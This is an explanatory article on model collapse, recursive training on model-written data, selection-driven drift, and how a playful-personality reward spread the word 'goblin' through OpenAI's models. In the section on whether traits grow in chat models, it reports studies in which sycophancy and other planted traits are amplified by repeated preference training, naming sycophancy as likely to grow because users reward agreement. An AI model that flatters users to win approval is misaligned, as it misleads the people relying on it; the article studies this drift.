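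Besides the error from a finite sample, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists two other sources of error from Shumailov and colleagues' work. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. These errors can be systematic, so they can push successive models in the same direction.

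Language models lose variety when they train on their own text. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) found that most measures of diversity fell over repeated rounds of training, and that the variety of sentence structures fell markedly. Even in scientific abstracts, which are fairly constrained, this variety eventually dropped below that of abstracts written by people. The paper concludes that such training affects the form of text more than its content. Single rewrites also narrowed text most clearly in its form.

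Shumailov and colleagues' language-model experiment had a milder outcome than the word "collapse" suggests. They trained OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. Its perplexity on real text rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models also produced text that the first would never have produced.

### Keeping the old data

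In these experiments, each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this practice with adding each new batch to all the old data. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each round's stories replaced the previous round's, the error on the original stories grew every round. By the tenth round, a model was writing sentences such as "It was other." When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the result is about how well later models match the original data, whether or not humans wrote it.

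A simplified version of their mathematics shows why the old data help so much. Let $w_i$ be the model's estimate of some quantity after round $i$. The previous model writes batch $i$, so a fit to that batch alone gives $w_{i-1}+e_i$, where $e_i$ is a new random error with variance $v$. If the batch replaces the old data, this is the new estimate, the errors add up, and the expected squared error after $t$ rounds is $tv$. If the batch joins $i-1$ earlier batches of the same size, the new estimate is

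$$w_i=\frac{(i-1)\,w_{i-1}+(w_{i-1}+e_i)}{i}=w_{i-1}+\frac{e_i}{i}$$

The new error counts for only $1/i$, and its square for $1/i^2$. The expected squared error is then $v\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots\right)$, which never exceeds about $1.64v$.

More data alone would not achieve this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a developer who discards the old data but has the model write a larger batch each round, to match the amount of data under accumulation. The terms are then $1/i$ instead of $1/i^2$, and their sum grows slowly without limit. After 100 rounds, the expected squared error is $100v$ with replacement, $5.2v$ with larger batches and $1.6v$ with accumulation. In the language-model experiments, larger batches slowed the decline but did not stop it.

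The error is bounded, but it is still larger than the expected squared error of $v$ from training only on the original batch, so in this calculation all of the added text did harm. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that a model trained on accumulated data can perform worse than one trained purely on real data. With image generators, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The generated faces still varied in gender, for instance, but the glasses and accessories disappeared.

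The calculation also assumes that errors are random and partly cancel, but a rewriter's habit shifts answers in the same direction every time. The rewriter that adds lists at 5% and removes them at 10% shows the difference. In this example, each student uses lists exactly as often as its training data do. The student answers the requests, and the rewriter revises those answers to train the next student. The table gives the share of the training data with a list, starting from human answers, 2% of which have one.

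| Training data in each round | After 1 round | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, rewritten afresh | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Only the latest rewritten answers | 6.7% | 27% | 33% |
| Human answers and every rewritten batch so far | 4.4% | 10% | 17% |
| Half human answers, half the latest rewritten ones | 4.4% | 6.1% | 6.1% |

Accumulating data greatly slows the habit's growth, but its share still approaches 33% because human answers make up an ever smaller part of the total. Keeping human answers at half of the data stops the growth at 6.1%. When a habit always shifts in one direction, the proportion of human text matters more than whether the developer has kept that text.

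### Eight meanings of collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they mean different things by it. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as a rise in error on real data, which can mean any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. Four concern the model's output, which might lose all its variance, lose its rare cases, merge distinct groups or include things that never occur in reality. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

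Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. In a study of image generators, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, since the error had stopped rising.

Even in the bell curve example, whether the expected error grows without limit depends on whether the variance estimate divides by $n-1$ or $n$. With $n-1$, the error grows without limit because the mean moves by a random amount each round, so its expected squared distance from the true mean after $t$ rounds is $t\sigma^2/n$. The loss of variance does not cause this growth. With $n$, the mean's steps shrink along with the variance, and the expected squared distance never exceeds $\sigma^2$. A typical run loses its variety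 in both versions.

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to the practice of deleting all earlier data after each round, which they consider unrealistic. Companies training large models have been adding data rather than discarding it, so the researchers expect developers to avoid the most catastrophic scenarios. They do take the loss of rare cases seriously and think research should focus on falling diversity. Their argument concerns pretraining on web text, however. Replacement is more realistic in instruction tuning, where a developer may well discard last year's answers because the new model writes better ones.

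Models also learn from one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. For several standard statistical models, they prove that error stays under control when every model receives information, directly or through others, from a stable source. Collapse occurs in models that learn from a source cut off from stable data. Mixing several teachers therefore gives no protection if one of them trains only on its own output. A model that no longer changes also counts as a stable source, so a fixed rewriter can keep a whole network stable while every model in it picks up the rewriter's habits.

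### Selection gives the drift a direction

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They generate several answers and keep the best, and people who post generated text or images online do much the same. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what this does over many rounds. The model produces $K$ candidates, and a selector with reward function $r$ picks candidate $x_k$ with probability

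$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

The next model trains only on the winners. If it copies them perfectly and $K$ is large, its distribution is $p_{t+1}(x)\propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$, and after $t$ rounds it is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to score well with a reward model while penalising departures from the starting model, has a solution of the same form. Ten rounds of training on winners are equivalent to reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of one tenth. A developer who uses only supervised fine-tuning can therefore be optimising a reward without intending to.

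Suppose a selector is twice as likely to pick an answer with a list as an otherwise equal answer without one. With many candidates, the odds of a list double each round. From a start of 2%, the share of answers with lists reaches 40% after five rounds and 95% after ten, and it approaches 100% with further rounds. In the earlier example, the share would have levelled off at 33% because the rewriter also removed lists, but nothing here offsets the selector's preference.

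Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward the selector gives an output, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The drift is therefore quick while candidates differ in reward, and it ends only when they all have the same reward. By then, the model produces only the kind of output that the selector rates highest.

They tested this with a generator of small photographs in ten categories. In each of ten rounds, it made 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the selector favoured images that a classifier identified as aeroplanes, the generator eventually made almost nothing else. In a second experiment, the selector favoured images that the classifier was confident about, whatever they showed. The classifier was more confident about some categories than others, so even this seemingly neutral test of quality made the proportions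 more and more uneven.

A model that filters its own answers could likewise favour its own style, and it would do so again in each round of retraining.

Including real data limits the drift. When two thirds of each training set were real photographs, the categories stayed roughly even, and the reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the model can move from the real data, but the proof requires the synthetic share of the training set to be below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of candidates per request. With four candidates, that share must be less than a quarter. Instruction-tuning datasets often contain far more model-written text, so the bound wouldn't apply to them.

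*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that hostile selectors can also steer the process, and that a limited amount of real data doesn't prevent this. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses what happens when people come to prefer what models already produce, and identifies drifting preferences and a loss of diversity as the risks. It treats the choice of real data, and how much to mix in, as ways for a developer to steer the outcome.

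### Whether traits grow in chat models

The theory assumes that models copy their data perfectly. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested real models in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, where "idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They gave Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, by training them on a few examples. Each model then answered open-ended questions, and the researchers trained the next model on those answers. GPT-4o mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later as amplification.

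With supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. One trait, given enough data, lasted for 20 rounds without growing. When models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

The exceptions did not hold up under small changes to the training. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples, but faded almost to nothing when it trained on 26. None of ten repeats of the 24-example run with different random seeds reproduced the growth. When a trait did grow, the text usually became incoherent. The most optimistic model ended up writing little besides lucky emojis.

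Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, gave a different result. In each round, the researchers continued training the latest model, with its own answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. This simulates users who always prefer the newest model. Optimism and the mystical tone grew reliably over a wide range of settings, and the answers often remained coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. When each round started again from the original model, the two traits mostly stopped growing.

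This agrees with Ferbach and colleagues' result that selection determines the direction of the drift. Plain retraining copies a trait with some loss, while repeatedly applying a preference to the same model strengthens the trait each round. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a trait likely to grow this way, because users may consistently reward agreement. The trait can also be trivial, such as the use of the word "goblin", which spread through OpenAI's models.

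The reassuring half of the result may not apply to drift through rewriting. The models in the supervised experiments answered questions directly, and no rewriter revised the answers between rounds. A rewriter with a fixed habit would add to the trait each time, as in the list example. The training sets were also small, and each trait's score came from only 12 questions.

### Strong skills grew and weak ones decayed

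A model's average score can stay level while its performance becomes more uneven. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in skills rather than style, using a method from educational testing that infers which skills a pupil has mastered from the pattern of right and wrong answers. After training on accumulated synthetic maths problems, Llama 3 8B got better at problems about data and money, which it had already handled well, but worse at algebra and at problems about time and schedules, where it had been weak.

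Luo and colleagues call this a polarization of competence and attribute it to the model's choice of questions. Without guidance, a model tends to write the kinds of problems it can already solve, so each round adds practice where the model needs it least. A rewriter could affect style in a similar way, by giving the next model more and more examples of the forms it already uses.

Their method, KITE, counters this in three ways. It asks the model for new problems that target its weak skills. It raises the probability of less likely words while the model writes these problems, so that the problems vary more. It then keeps problems on which the model's plausible answers disagree moderately, since unanimous answers suggest that there is little to learn and wild disagreement suggests that the problem is too hard. Each round adds 500 problems and trains a new model, starting from the same original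 model, on all the data so far, including the human data.

The table gives average scores, in percent, over four reasoning benchmarks after five rounds. In the Self-Instruct row, the model wrote new problems without such guidance.

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 59.5 | 46.3 | 43.5 | 57.2 |
| Human only | 71.9 | 60.7 | 47.5 | 44.6 | 58.5 |
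| Human and Self-Instruct | 71.5 | 60.0 | 46.7 | 43.9 | 57.6 |
| Human and KITE | 72.9 | 61.5 | 48.4 | 45.2 | 59.2 |

Every model did worse with added unguided synthetic problems than with the human data alone, though none collapsed, as in the calculation for accumulated data. Training with KITE beat training on the human data by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Luo and colleagues consider these small gains most reliable on school maths. When they ran Llama 3.2 3B for nine rounds, it kept improving on every benchmark by smaller and smaller amounts.

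The targeting seems to matter most. Without it, Llama 3 8B averaged 43.2%, slightly below its score before this training. But Luo and colleagues did not measure the individual skills again after using KITE, so they have not shown that the weak ones recovered. The process also relied partly on an outside model, GPT-5 mini, which checked and corrected the answers in every round. Such a model can catch a wrong result in algebra, but it has no comparable way to tell that an answer's style has drifted.

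## How the word "goblin" spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best documented case of a style loop in models that the public uses. Unlike the traits that researchers planted in small models for the retraining experiments, this habit was unintended. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

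### A personality and its reward

Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked for those words to be included. Since GPT-5.1's launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common. A rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, and the figures did not look especially alarming at the time.

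The increase with GPT-5.4, a few months later, was bigger and easier to trace. The creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. This setting gave the model an instruction to be a playful, wise mentor and to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, the word was therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it:

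$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

The instruction explains some of this, since a model told to be playful will use more playful metaphors. But mentions had grown from one model to the next, and OpenAI suspected that its training was contributing. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the other rewards, tending to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

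That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the bonus was. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably playful in other ways too. OpenAI would have to score pairs of answers that differ only in that word. But whether the bonus was for the word or for the playfulness hardly matters for the spread of the habit, because rewarding answers for one trait also reinforces whatever else they have in common.

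### How it reached ordinary answers

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present. OpenAI tracked the two words during training with and without that instruction, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. This is what we would expect if training had raised the log odds of the word by the same amount $k$ in every context $c$:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(c)}{1-p_{\text{new}}(c)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(c)}{1-p_{\text{old}}(c)}+k$$

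This multiplies a rare word's frequency by about $e^k$ in every context. On this reading, the model learned a general tendency to use the word "goblin", and the Nerdy instruction only made that tendency more visible.

A habit learned under one instruction doesn't always spread like this. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small open models on answers containing "goblin" under a single system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), then counted the word under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, as OpenAI's did, the two rates differed by 61.9 percentage points, so the habit was mostly confined to the training prompt.

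Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how far a prompt shifts the model's internal activations from their state with no system prompt. A new behaviour spreads further when the shift is smaller. Across 15 prompts, the correlation between the size of the shift and how little a behaviour spread averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

By that account, a habit learned under the Nerdy instruction should have spread less than it did. Another of their experiments suggests why it may have spread further. When a model had first learned to use "goblin" with no system prompt, further training under other prompts raised the word's frequency about equally everywhere, and the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. If the word had already entered the data for OpenAI's ordinary answers, the Nerdy reward could have spread it more easily. The parallel is loose, because these models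 learned from explicit examples and OpenAI's habit began with a reward.

### The loop, step by step

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | Known, since OpenAI designed the reward for this |
| 2. Some rewarded answers contain the creature words | Measured in the audit |
| 3. The words become more common in answers the model writes during training | Measured, with and without the Nerdy instruction |
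| 4. Developers reuse such answers for supervised fine-tuning | Partly measured: GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with the words |
| 5. The model becomes still more inclined to use the words | Inferred |

For the fourth step, OpenAI searched the data and found "goblin" and "gremlin" in many places. Further investigation also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI did not publish how many examples there were or what share of them earlier models had written.

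The fifth step is plausible, because a student model needs little data to pick up a format. Measuring its effect would require comparing two copies of the same model, one fine-tuned with the creature examples and one without them. OpenAI has published no such comparison, and says only that later training "can" spread or reinforce a tic, especially if developers reuse the outputs. The reward started the habit, and OpenAI says the reuse of answers reinforced it but doesn't estimate by how much. Roe and colleagues' experiments suggest that the reward mattered more, since plain retraining seldom strengthened a trait but repeated selection did.

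### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even when Nerdy answers were excluded. The habit clearly no longer depended on the Nerdy instruction that had accompanied the reward.

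Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, and readers could see it on GitHub before OpenAI explained it. Such an instruction suppresses a habit without removing it, and may not suppress it completely. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that some models keep using em dashes when explicitly told not to.

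Zhao and colleagues tested a way to prevent the spread during training. They added a penalty for any change in how the model answers without a system prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before training, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the goblin examples with their system prompt. Qwen3-4B then used "goblin" in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt and 4.5% under the others. Mixing in answers the model had written earlier, without a system prompt, worked about as well. A developer could in principle keep a playful personality this way while limiting its spread to ordinary answers. The method would not help if the ordinary fine-tuning data already contained goblins, because the model would learn to use them from that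 data.

It is unclear whether newer OpenAI models still have the habit of using "goblin". Models trained after the fixes should have less of it, but no later count of the word seems to be public. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases. The complaints it describes about GPT-6 Astra concern dense wording and repeated explanations. Even if a later count showed that the habit was gone, it would not show how much the reuse of answers had contributed, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time.

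Casual testing can't settle the matter either. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, describes about an hour of failed attempts to get OpenAI's models to say "goblin" in simple one-message chats. A habit that is rare and depends on context can be absent from a few dozen conversations even if it is obvious across millions.

### "Delve" and other overused words

Researchers outside the companies have investigated similar habits without access to the rewards or the training data. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had suddenly become common in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT overused. They found no sign that the words came from the training text, a particular variety of English or the model's design. ChatGPT's abstracts were much more predictable than human ones to the chat version of Llama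 2, but about equally predictable to the pretrained version. This suggests that something in the later training contributed, but the chat version had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

In a follow-up paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the pretrained and chat versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained version's text and 51.4 times in the chat version's. They also recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, chosen to resemble the workers AI companies hire as raters. Each participant chose between abstracts that contained many of the words the chat version favoured and abstracts that contained few. Nearly half of the ratings failed quality checks. In the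 remaining 4,039, participants chose the abstract with more of those words 52.4% of the time.

Preference training can amplify a bias this small. In the standard model of preferences, a win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a difference in reward of $\ln(0.524/0.476)\approx 0.096$. If the penalty for departing from the original model is weighted at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the favoured version by $e^{0.96}$, about 2.6. A weaker penalty makes this factor larger.

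However, the study doesn't explain its most extreme case, the word "nuanced". Raters preferred the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", so preferences like theirs would have made the word rarer. Juzek and Ward suggest that people may have begun to notice the word and object to it, as they did with "delve".

Supervised fine-tuning is another possible cause. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to pick a word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Among open models with released versions from each stage of training, the largest shift toward the answers most models give came during supervised fine-tuning, which is also when "serendipity" appeared. Later stages changed little. Picking one word is a different task from writing an abstract, so this result doesn't rule out a role for preferences in the case of "delve".

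The two explanations also overlap. If a model trained on human preferences writes the fine-tuning data for another model, the second model can pick up the raters' tastes during supervised fine-tuning, before raters have judged any of its own answers. Comparing the second model's training stages would then show that the habit began in supervised fine-tuning, but not that it came from the first model's raters. OpenAI could trace "goblin" further back because it had the rewards, the answers from training and the fine-tuning data.

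### Habits without a keyword

"Goblin" was easy to trace because it is a single word with few legitimate uses in most conversations. Users recognised it as odd, OpenAI could count it in every model and dataset, and the company could delete the examples without losing much. The word's rarity helped people notice it, but common habits can be measured too. If half of a model's answers contained an unnecessary hedge, and training multiplied the odds by 2.75, about as much as for "goblin" after GPT-5.1, the share would rise to 73%. Anyone who counted hedges would see that increase, but deciding what to count is harder for hedges than for a single word.

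This is hard even when there is a phrase to search for, such as "rather than". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found the phrase 0.13 times per 1,000 words in language-technology papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026. Two experienced researchers, who didn't know where each sentence came from, found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, but they seldom agreed on which ones. A filter that deleted every sentence with the phrase would remove mostly acceptable writing.

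Zamaraeva and colleagues also found that both the raters behind public preference datasets and open reward models favour the construction. They conjecture that comparing answers in pairs causes the overuse. A contrast can make a single answer look careful, and raters who compare two answers at a time don't see it repeated across many. The same could be true of hedging, closing summaries or a fixed sentence rhythm, which become tiresome only through repetition.

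Preference training doesn't always produce such constructions. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y", which commercial models used 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 times in human text. Ten of twelve open models used it fewer than 0.5 times. The twelve included versions from before and after fine-tuning, and some trained on preferences. The cause is presumably more specific, perhaps a particular reward or source of training answers, but outsiders can't inspect either in a commercial model.

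OpenAI's audit would work for habits like these if a program or a judge model could label the answers that have them. Staff could compare the rewards for hedged and unhedged answers to the same task, much as they did for goblins. But someone would first have to suspect hedging, and the label would have to distinguish needless hedging from the caution appropriate in, for example, a medical answer. A judge model that also hedges needlessly may not make that distinction well.
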